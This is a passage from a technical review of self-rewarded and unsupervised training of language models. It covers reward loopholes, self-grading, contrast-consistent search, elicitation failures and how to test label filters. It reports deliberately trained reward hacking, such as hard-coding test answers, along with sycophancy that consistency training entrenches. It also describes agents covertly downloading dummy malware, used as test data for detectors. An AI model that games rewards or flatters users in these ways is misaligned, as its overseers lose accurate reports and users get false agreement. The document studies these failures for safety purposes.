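A developer can drop the vote and reward the model directly for being confident. This takes less computation and needs no program to compare answers, but each measure of confidence has its own loophole. A comparison by He and colleagues tested five rewards, with the settings tuned for each separately. Two were versions of entropy, the spread of the model's predictions over possible next tokens.

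| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Answers became very short |
| Entropy, two versions | Low average uncertainty per token | Solutions filled up with repeated text |
| Self-certainty | Token predictions far from an even spread over the vocabulary | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | The same final answer as most other samples | Slow decline |

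The first two loopholes follow from arithmetic. If the model gives every token a probability of 99%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 90% and a 500-token solution has less than 1%, so cutting the reasoning raises the reward. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but rewards padding. If a 100-token solution has an average uncertainty of 0.5 per token and the model adds 900 repeated tokens that it can predict with certainty, the average falls to 0.05.

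Self-certainty did comparatively well in this test, but it collapsed in every setting that Rahman et al. tried. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which could be trained with majority votes, failed after about 200 steps of mathematics training with self-certainty. The separate tuning by He et al. may explain the difference, and their comparison covered only one pass through the data.

### Letting the model grade itself

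Another option is self-grading, in which the developer prompts the model to judge each solution and rewards those the model accepts. Unlike a vote, a grader can reward the right answer when most samples are wrong. In the example above, it could reward the 35% and reject the 45%. This works only to the extent that the model judges solutions better than it writes them.

A false-acceptance rate measured before training is a poor guide to what happens later. In a made-up example, a grader accepts 90% of correct solutions, 5% of plainly wrong ones and 90% of persuasive wrong ones, and each update multiplies the weight of accepted solutions by e.

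| Updates | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 46% | 39% | 15% | 29% |
| 3 | 67% | 10% | 22% | 63% |

The grader has not changed, but its false-acceptance rate has more than tripled because training removed the errors it could catch. Accuracy more than doubled over the same updates, so a rising false-acceptance rate doesn't always mean the model is getting worse. In this example, accuracy would level off at 75%.

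The long-run result depends on whether any kind of wrong solution passes more often than correct ones. If the grader accepted 95% of the persuasive wrong solutions, accuracy would still rise at first. But the persuasive solutions would gain slightly on the correct ones with every update and outnumber them after about 33 updates. A developer who tested the grader only during the first few updates would see only rising accuracy.

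He and colleagues observed something like the milder case. They trained Qwen3 base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and let each model grade its own solutions. The share of correct rewards fell at around step 200, as the model found wrong solutions that passed its own grading. The share then recovered and settled above 50%. True accuracy kept rising throughout and ended well above the accuracy reached with an entropy reward.

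Countdown is close to an ideal case for self-grading because finding the right combination requires a search, but checking it takes only a line of arithmetic. Even so, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two grading prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. These results provide little evidence about self-grading on essays or advice, where a persuasive wrong answer is much harder to recognise.

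### Safeguards that use only the model

Fixing the labels before training starts breaks the loop, because the model can still learn a wrong label but can't change it. To test how much harm such labels do, Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the gold labels on 2,048 problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean ones. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse once 50% of the labels were wrong.

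The same Qwen2.5 family often collapsed when its labels came from a vote that changed as the model trained, which suggests that the feedback does more damage than the errors themselves. The comparison isn't exact, since the remaining fixed labels were gold. The suggestion also seems to conflict with Zhu and Kang's finding that accuracy falls steadily as the share of fixed wrong labels rises. Much of the difference may be because keeping some gains is easier than matching the results from clean labels.

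Fixed labels can't improve as the model does, and Wilson and colleagues found that older votes became less useful for training. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the vote from a second copy of the model, the teacher, which slowly follows the model being trained. At first the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each step, so it needs about 69 steps to close half the gap. By the end it moves 0.01% per step. If the model suddenly switched to answering "0", it would earn no reward at first, because the teacher would still be voting for other answers.

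In their other safeguard, Qwen3-32B, a separate and larger model, rewords each question. The model in training answers both versions, and the majority answer to one serves as the label for the other. The table gives accuracy after training on about 14,000 maths problems.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, AMC | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
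| No training | 72.4% | 20.9% | 39.2% | 10.5% |
| Current model's vote | 78.6% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 17.6% |
| Vote on the reworded question | 78.4% | 51.2% | 46.0% | 20.9% |
| Original model's vote | 78.0% | 51.7% | 45.0% | 17.9% |
| Slow teacher's vote | 80.6% | 54.4% | 49.8% | 19.7% |
| Slow teacher and rewording | 81.6% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 21.8% |
| Gold labels | 86.6% | 61.8% | 49.4% | 25.9% |

The slow teacher helped on all four measures. Label accuracy rose steadily during training with the slow teacher, but stayed almost flat with the original model as a frozen teacher. The score for the current model's vote seems too high given that its labels ended up near zero accuracy, so it presumably comes from a checkpoint before the worst of the collapse. A developer without gold labels couldn't reliably pick that checkpoint, so the slow teacher would probably help them more than the table suggests.

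Rewording prevented a collapse on one training set, MATH, but not on the 14,000 problems in the table. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the MATH questions are easier to reword in varied ways. The method can also fail because a model that answers "0" to everything gives the same answer to both wordings, so the two votes agree.

The slow teacher has a similar limit. If the model in training drifts towards one answer and stays there, the teacher eventually follows. Zhang and colleagues' runs lasted about 300 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run took about 1,000 steps to fail, so it isn't clear whether the teacher prevents the collapse or only delays it.

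A small training set also helps. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more it learned to raise the reward without getting better. The results for 32 and 512 problems each held in three repetitions. Training on a 40-problem test set was also safe, and accuracy rose both on those problems and on AIME 2024.

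They suspect that with 32 problems, the model memorises an answer to each without changing its general behaviour. With 512 problems, its outputs moved about twice as far by one measure. Another likely reason is that a small set soon stops providing a training signal, since questions on which all the samples agree add nothing to the update. Because the training set must stay small, the method can adapt a model to a particular test or task but can't be used for large-scale training.

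One safeguard meant to stop rare answers from disappearing is the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty's weight β at 1, the wrong answer in the earlier example would stop at 69%. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and the penalty has no practical effect. A penalty strong enough to stop the wrong answer would also stop the model from settling on right ones.

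Yang, Xia and colleagues instead reduce the weight of questions on which the samples contain few different answers (three or fewer when there are 32 samples). The weight depends on how varied the answers to other questions in the batch are, and it can shrink to almost nothing. This slows the model's convergence on a single answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. With ordinary confidence-weighted voting, their method raised average accuracy on the three maths sets from 52.5% to 53.3%. A different voting method, which also uses confidence records from earlier steps, raised it to 53.8%, still far below the 78.7% achieved by training with gold labels.

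SCOPE, a 2025 method, also weights the vote by the model's confidence. This can select a right answer that fewer samples reach with more confidence, but it makes matters worse when the model is confidently wrong.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed version that bases the reward on the model's reasoning. In correct solutions, the paper observes, the model tends to rate the final answer most likely from early on, while in wrong ones it switches between answers. The method measures, after each step, the probability the model assigns to each answer it has sampled. Consistency is the share of steps after which the solution's own answer is the most likely. Volatility is how far through the solution another answer was last ahead. If the solution's own answer leads after eight of ten steps and last falls behind 30% of the way through, consistency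 is 0.8 and volatility is 0.3. Solutions with high consistency and low volatility get a higher reward, and a bonus for less predictable steps encourages variety.

With this reward, Llama 3.2 3B reached 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for reinforcement learning with gold labels. But the reward doesn't seem to rule out the "0" collapse. A model that has learned to end every solution with 0 would also predict 0 at every step, so it would score as perfectly consistent with no volatility. The bonus for variety discourages this, and the model's reasoning may take longer to corrupt than its final answer. Still, the reward measures another form of agreement within the same model.

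### Safeguards that bring in outside information

A developer can add outside information before the self-rewarded training begins. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on worked reasoning for about 43,500 maths problems, keeping only reasoning that led to the correct answer. Majority-vote training then improved the model, although it had not improved Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Training first on the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not help. More pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains, but only when combined with the worked reasoning.

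They attribute this to faithfulness, or how well a solution's steps support its answer. Before this preparation, Llama models quickly reached high rewards with reasoning that often didn't lead to the answer they gave. The preparation improves the solutions being voted on but doesn't change the vote itself, so a model can still earn the highest reward by giving every question the same answer.

A stronger fix is to change the reward itself. LADDER, a 2025 system that He and colleagues describe, trains a model to find integrals. Integrals are hard to find, but a program can check a proposed one by evaluating it numerically at several points. A wrong answer earns nothing, however many samples agree on it, and the check stays just as strict as the model improves. Software tests and proof checkers can supply rewards in the same way.

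Ordinary text is another outside source. In a method called RPT, the model reasons about how a passage continues and gets a reward if its prediction matches the next word. People wrote the passage before training began, so the model can't raise its reward by agreeing with itself. But the passage can contain misconceptions, and the model is rewarded for predicting those too.

Where no such check exists, the developer can still hold out a few hundred gold labels and stop training when accuracy on them falls. With 200 held-out questions, a measured accuracy of around 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch a collapse well before the model answers "0" to everything, but too imprecise to detect a slow loss of two or three points.

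## When the wrong pattern passes every check

Wen and colleagues designed one task that they expected ICM to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They then asked Llama 70B which poem was better, without mentioning the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing.

Their explanation is that the intended property wasn't salient, meaning the model doesn't associate it with the task strongly enough to label by it. Llama presumably has some notion of a good poem, and ICM's labels may well have followed it, but that notion has little to do with the sun.

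If a model consistently judges poems by a standard the developer didn't intend, its labels would pass any check that relies only on the model. The model picks one winner in each comparison, so it never labels both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. It prefers the same poem when it judges the pair again, so a majority vote is stable. Each label is also easy to predict from the others, because they all reflect one idea of quality. The labels are wrong only because the developer wanted something else, which a score based on these checks doesn't measure.

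The intended labels would probably have scored well too. After a hundred pairs in which the poem with "sun" always wins, a model should predict the next label with high confidence. But ICM starts from a few random labels and builds on the model's existing predictions, and nothing in the instructions would lead the model to predict that poems with "sun" win.

A developer who has gold labels to compare can see that an accuracy near 50% is a failure, but a pattern that partly matches the intended one is easier to misread. If the model labels by a property that agrees with the intended one on 80% of examples, the labels are 80% accurate and look like a good set with some random noise. Because the mistakes share a cause, however, they can add up in training instead of cancelling out.

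### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have analysed this problem most closely for contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the baselines in the ICM experiments. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when its answers are false. A model trained to imitate people may repeat a misconception even though its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, distinguish the true claim from the false one. CCS uses the activations and leaves the model unchanged:

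1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the most prominent difference between the two groups would be their last word.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns a statement's activations into a probability that the statement is true.

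Training the probe requires no gold labels. If *p*₊ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and *p*₋ the probability for the "No" statement, the loss for one question is

loss = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. Like other symmetric constraints, the loss doesn't determine which side means True.

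CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for calibrated prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. For one model, UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of prompting from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

The original argument for the method was that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. If that were right, a probe with a low loss would probably be tracking truth.

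### Any yes-or-no feature fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the argument fails for the CCS loss. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, and let *h* be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Then choose the probe

*p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h*

The first term of the loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The second is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)², which is also 0 because *h* is either 0 or 1. The loss can't go below zero, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to every question is *h*.

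Suppose the property is "the question contains a digit".

| Question | *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Loss | Probe's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is 7 a prime number? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

The probe is right half the time and has a perfect loss.

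A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for ordinary probabilities. They take any probe and any target property, and replace *p*₊ with 1 − *p*₊ and *p*₋ with 1 − *p*₋ wherever the probe's answer differs from the target. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is just as far from 1, so the first term stays the same. The second term also stays the same after a small correction to the original formula that makes values near 1 count as just as confident as values near 0. The new probe has exactly the old probe's loss but gives the target property as its answer.

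These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe can't detect a property that the activations don't encode in a usable form. The property it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, so a low loss by itself is no evidence that the probe has found truth.

### Which feature the probe finds

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in practice by adding distracting features to standard datasets. They compared CCS with two general methods for finding the main division in a set of activations. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which they vary most. The main results are for Chinchilla, a 70B model, on film reviews.

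The researchers first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. PCA, k-means and CCS had all classified the reviews well without the extra word, but with it their accuracy fell to chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did a large share of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

In a more natural test, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and added a randomly chosen opinion from her about each one. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, a single mention of her view did not have this effect, but several repetitions did. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may simply detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the statement, rather than represent what Alice believes.

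In another test, Alice's opinion was only implied. The examples in the prompt showed her sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes learned to give her wrong answers for companies while sorting the other topics correctly. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate. A developer who spot-checked only texts about albums and animals would have found nothing wrong with the CCS probes.

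A probe trained on gold labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would explain, although PCA does not use the consistency between "Yes" and "No". Much of CCS's success may therefore come from how it pairs the statements rather than from its loss.

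Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the answer to this criticism, and it excludes most of the labellings that satisfy the CCS loss. Random labels that satisfy the constraints would still be hard to predict from one another, because there is no pattern to learn. But mutual predictability doesn't favour truth over other patterns the model recognises. A wrong property can score higher than the right one if the model finds it easier to apply, as an all-True labelling can.

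Farquhar and colleagues expect further consistency checks to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent under negation and under more elaborate rules. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features are this consistent. If there were only a few, a defender of CCS could argue that a developer could list them and pick the right one.

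### Features more salient than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, tests more methods on more realistic data. The prompting methods use the model's preference for one answer word over the other as a score. Their prompts contain no examples, randomly labelled examples, or bootstrapped examples. The probing methods include CCS and PCA. The paper also tests easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a developer trains on gold labels for an easy task and hopes the result carries over to a hard one. The easy task is judging whether one number is larger than another.

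The experiments included no methods that fine-tune the model and used bootstrapping instead of the full ICM search, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM. The experiments also did not include models that mislabel on purpose.

The first challenge was a feature more salient than truth. Each maths question came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and Llama 3.1 8B had to judge which was more correct. The researchers then added a feature to one of the solutions, chosen at random.

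| Feature | How it was added | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The prompt mentions that a professor gave the same answer as this solution | More than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Less than 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. The explanation is plausible but somewhat circular, since the damage is also the evidence for the salience. Unlike the other two features, a professor's opinion is usually good evidence in ordinary text, so relying on it is a reasonable habit that happened to fail here.

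LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, already labels each statement for both factual correctness and political leaning, which are unrelated, so it needed no added feature. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels agreed more with political leaning than with factual correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with political leaning.

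Some of this may be due to missing knowledge rather than salience. An 8B model answering without reasoning first may be unable to determine whether a politician's claim about a budget was right. But the claim's wording often reveals the speaker's politics, so the model can classify political leaning without the facts.

That explanation fits a third dataset less well. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, with labels for toxicity, sexual explicitness and similar properties. Both toxicity and explicitness should be visible in the text. Yet when prompted about explicitness, nearly every method produced labels that agreed with the toxicity labels about as closely as with the explicitness labels, or more closely. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception, although it had failed on LIAR.

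### Unbalanced data

The second challenge was a training set in which almost every example has the same gold label. Developers normally face this when they look for rare failures among mostly safe behaviour, and without gold labels they may not know how rare the failures are.

CCS should have particular trouble because it subtracts averages. If every claim in the training set is correct, every statement ending in "True" is true and every statement ending in "False" is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false as well as the difference between the two words. CCS and PCA did become significantly less accurate when the training set contained only correct maths solutions. By the same reasoning, training on only incorrect solutions should also reduce accuracy, but both methods did at least as well as on balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call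 this surprising and do not explain it.

A more realistic dataset contained sequences of ten shell commands that an AI agent had run. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a dummy malware file while appearing to carry out an ordinary task. Canavan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sequence gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

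When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation scored above 0.75. Its probe, trained on number comparisons, scored 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model, where CCS had scored 0.75 with balanced data. Imbalance can't affect this probe, because it isn't trained on the shell commands. It is less clear why learning to compare numbers would help to find malware. Perhaps the probe learns a general distinction between true and false statements, which the larger model applies to more subjects.

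Even these scores may be somewhat too high. At least one command came from a weaker model in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could partly separate the two groups by the style of the commands.

### Questions without an answer

For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as one that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental liberty. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions, high for correct ones and low for incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims. The developer could then discard the middle. They measured this with the 70B model:

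relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / [½ Var(maths) + ½ Var(politics) + ¼ (difference between the mean scores)²]

Var is the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread. If all the political claims score close to the maths average, relative confidence approaches 100%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

No method that lacked gold labels for the task reached 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the two averages are equal, a value of 60% means the variance of the political scores is two-thirds that of the maths scores. A confidence threshold would then let through many political claims that have no correct label.

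The methods failed in different ways. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident about politics. CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics, which is the most prominent division in the mixed data but is unrelated to truth. Canavan and colleagues accept that such an abrupt mixture is unrealistic. A dataset of research questions that range gradually from settled to speculative might not produce the same separation.

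A probe learned to give middling scores when the researchers trained it on gold labels, with 0.5 as the target for political claims. So the model's activations contain information about which claims are matters of opinion, but the unsupervised methods didn't use it.

### Two partial remedies

One remedy was to combine many predictors in the hope that at least some would track the wanted property. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading PCA components. One version weighted the probes by consensus, adding them one at a time and reversing any that disagreed with the current group on at least half of the examples.

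Consensus can fail because most probes may be following the wrong feature. If most of them respond to political leaning, for example, reversing the rest to agree with them strengthens that feature's influence. Ensembles of PCA components still did better than the other methods on LIAR, perhaps because each component captures a different kind of variation, so less prominent features have some influence.

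The other remedy was to add gold labels from an easy task, comparing numbers. One version trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and these labels. Another weighted the probes in an ensemble by how well they did on the easy task, with a formula that gives a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

These remedies made the labels more robust to some salient features, but none worked reliably across the three challenges. The PCA ensemble weighted by the easy task, for instance, ranked the maths solutions poorly in the mixed dataset. Normalising clusters of activations separately, which other researchers had proposed for this problem, also made little difference when the prompt included the professor's opinion. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that each had equal influence made the results worse.

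### Making a misbehaving model more consistent

In these tests, the wrong pattern comes from the data or the prompt, but it can also come from the model's earlier training. For example, the model may have learned to agree with whatever the user says. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies whether training a model to agree with itself removes such habits or strengthens them.

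They deliberately trained models to misbehave in one of four ways, had the models label new data, and trained them again on the result. The study covered seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The four kinds of misbehaviour were:

- **Reward hacking:** for example, hard-coding the answers to software tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice, to other subjects.
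- **Spurious correlations:** judging restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue, such as whether they mention the ambience.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a question about greatest common divisors. The training examples contained only users whose answers were right, so the model learned to confirm without learning to check.

Five methods generated labels. In four of them, the model chose the most probable of three answers, rewrote its own draft, scored its answer and put the score in the label, or kept an answer only if it gave the same one in another format. In the fifth, a separate ranking model chose among answers the model had generated in different ways. Two other methods, BCT and ACT, trained the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. BCT compared the written answers, and ACT compared the activations.

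The results varied so much from run to run that Africa and Mani mainly report how often a behaviour became less common. A value of 50% means no overall tendency.

| Behaviour | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change with BCT | Average change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
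| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

(The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but the counts for the four behaviours add up to 682.)

Africa and Mani propose that consistency weakens brittle habits and strengthens coherent ones. Reward hacking took many forms. One model repeated the same question to inflate a count, and another guessed at the test cases. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of praise and agreement. The researchers also compared the labels that an 8B and a 70B model produced for the same prompts. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. A sycophantic answer is therefore likely to survive a change of wording or format.

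Keeping only the highest-scoring of several answers can make a pattern more common. Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and flattering answers always score higher than the rest. The best of three answers then flatters the user whenever at least one of them does, which happens 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the time. If flattering answers always score lower, the share falls to 0.4³, or 6%. If the scores are unrelated to flattery, it stays at 40%.

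But in most of the experiments, the scores had little relation to misbehaviour. Generating a single answer reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the change came from training on text whose overall style and content differed from the model's previous output.

Sycophancy may work differently. Training on one unselected answer per prompt lowered it by 0.7 points on average, while training on drafts the models had revised raised it by 7.8 points and training on their most probable answers raised it by 4.2. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to selection and scoring. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with scores that were mostly unrelated to misbehaviour, and revising a draft isn't selection as in the example above. Choosing answers with a separate reward model also reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy, so the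 pattern doesn't depend on a model checking its own work.

There are exceptions. Llama base models became much more sycophantic, by 19.8 points on average, but the instruction-tuned versions hardly changed (−0.2 points). After training, the 70B models showed more reward hacking but no emergent misalignment, though each condition had only one run. Earlier studies found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy, but those studies started with ordinary models whose answers to neutral prompts were already mostly honest. Africa and Mani's models often flattered the user even without the cue, so training them to answer cued prompts as they answered neutral ones preserved the flattery.

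The models' misbehaviour was also artificial, and other models judged many of the outcomes. The results show that consistency training can strengthen existing misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in deployed models.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) bears on this only indirectly. It trains a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself to match, starting from ordinary instruction-tuned models without a planted bad habit. Changing the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B to match its stated rules cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15.0% to 0.5%. When the method instead changed the rules to match the behaviour, another model that used the rules to write requests Llama should refuse was right 92% of the time, up from 36%.

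Whether a consistency constraint entrenches sycophancy depends partly on whether it changes the model's description or its behaviour. Changing the description to fit the behaviour would produce an honest account of the sycophancy, which could help a developer find it but wouldn't reduce it. Changing the behaviour to fit the description would help only if the description condemned flattery, because a model that is described as agreeing with every user, and does so, is already consistent.

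Pres and colleagues also found that the models often drifted towards rules too vague to be wrong, such as "be safe". They had to add a structured prompt, a penalty for needless refusals, and a jury of models with different ethical outlooks. The data also contributed, because Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all the requests, so a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one. This resembles the problem with unbalanced datasets, which lack the examples that would separate two patterns.

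### Telling the model which property to label

A fair objection to the sun-poem test is that the prompt didn't include an instruction to prefer poems that mention the sun. With that instruction, a keyword search could have produced the labels. In practice, developers can describe the property they want, and the results on maths verdicts and TruthfulQA suggest that a short description is often enough.

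The LIAR and Civil Comments results are a stronger challenge to this reply, because their prompts did name the wanted property. They asked whether a statement was factually correct or a comment sexually explicit, and most methods still labelled by some other property at least as much as by the one named. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the unsupervised methods were more accurate on the same TruthfulQA questions when the prompt told Chinchilla to take each question literally and avoid common myths. This is a weakness because a developer without gold labels can't tell which of several reasonable prompts is best.

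A more theoretical version of the defence draws on *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, which describes coherence optimisation as unsupervised in itself but semi-supervised as part of the full training pipeline. On this view, pretraining should help the model pick out the intended concept. But pretraining also teaches a model to recognise political leaning and to trust professors, so it makes the intended concept available without ensuring that this concept is the most salient.

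A written principle gives the model more guidance than a single question. Wen and colleagues propose using ICM to label which of two replies better follows each principle in a constitution, a written set of rules for the model's behaviour, and then training the model on those labels. They add that people would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended. Nobody has tried this on the three challenges. A principle such as "prefer the accurate answer, even if an expert disagrees" might well help with the professor's opinion, but the developer has to know about that problem already to write the principle.

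Using a few easy gold labels is the best-supported version of the reply, though the support is mixed. It gave the highest score on the shell commands with the 70B model but did not fix LIAR or Civil Comments. One likely reason is that the easy task had no examples that could separate the competing properties. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so their labels give no evidence of whether a probe responds to politics or to truth.

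The choice of gold examples therefore matters more than their number. Suppose a wrong property matches the right one on 90% of examples. Ten gold labels chosen at random will all fit both properties 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%. A single reliable label is enough if the developer chooses an example on which the two properties differ, such as an easy sum that the professor gets wrong. Mahbub and colleagues saw a large gain for Nigeria from four gold labels chosen where the model was least certain, which also suggests that a few well-chosen labels can help a lot.

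Developers can write such examples only for competing properties they have thought of. Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about properties that people can't detect, on tasks too hard for people to label. If a company used these methods to find AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, it would have no gold labels from the task itself. The model's labels could then follow the wrong property for a long time before anyone found out.

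## Testing a filter before relying on it

A developer can test a filter with a few hundred gold labels before training on the labels it keeps. The test is more trustworthy if the developer decides beforehand which results would lead them to reject the filter, and if the annotators who supply the gold labels don't see the model's labels.

### Sampling the kept and rejected labels

The developer first checks a random sample of the kept labels. If 180 of 200 are correct, the estimated accuracy of the kept labels is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 4 percentage points. When a sample contains no errors, this formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The developer can instead find the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain no errors only 5% of the time. For 100 labels, that rate is about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

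| Gold labels checked | Margin if 90% are correct | Highest plausible error rate if all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |

When one label is rare, the developer should sample each kind of label separately. If 5% of an AI agent's logs are unsafe, marking every log safe is 95% accurate, so one overall sample could make the labels look reliable even if the filter had kept no "unsafe" ones. With separate samples, the developer would notice at once that those labels were missing.

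Gold labels can also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examines labels that mark whether a summary contains unsupported claims. When two models agreed on a label that differed from the dataset's, human adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. A developer who rechecks gold labels should include some that match the model's, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.

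Checking a sample of the rejected labels shows how often the filter discards correct ones. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 800 finance questions in many altered forms, such as paraphrases, translations and reordered options. They counted an answer as reliable if its consistency across the altered forms was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This filter kept 90% of the answers and raised accuracy from 91.3% to 94.2%. But 1,577 of the 2,378 rejected answers were correct, so the filter discarded about two correct answers for every wrong one. It also kept 60% of the wrong answers.

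A stricter threshold would have helped little, because for 78% of the wrong answers that passed, the model had given the same answer every time. The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so the percentages are less certain than that total suggests. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample in each new subject to measure the errors that pass the filter.

A filter also needs a new test when the prompt or model changes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

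| Model and prompt | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 77% | 48% |

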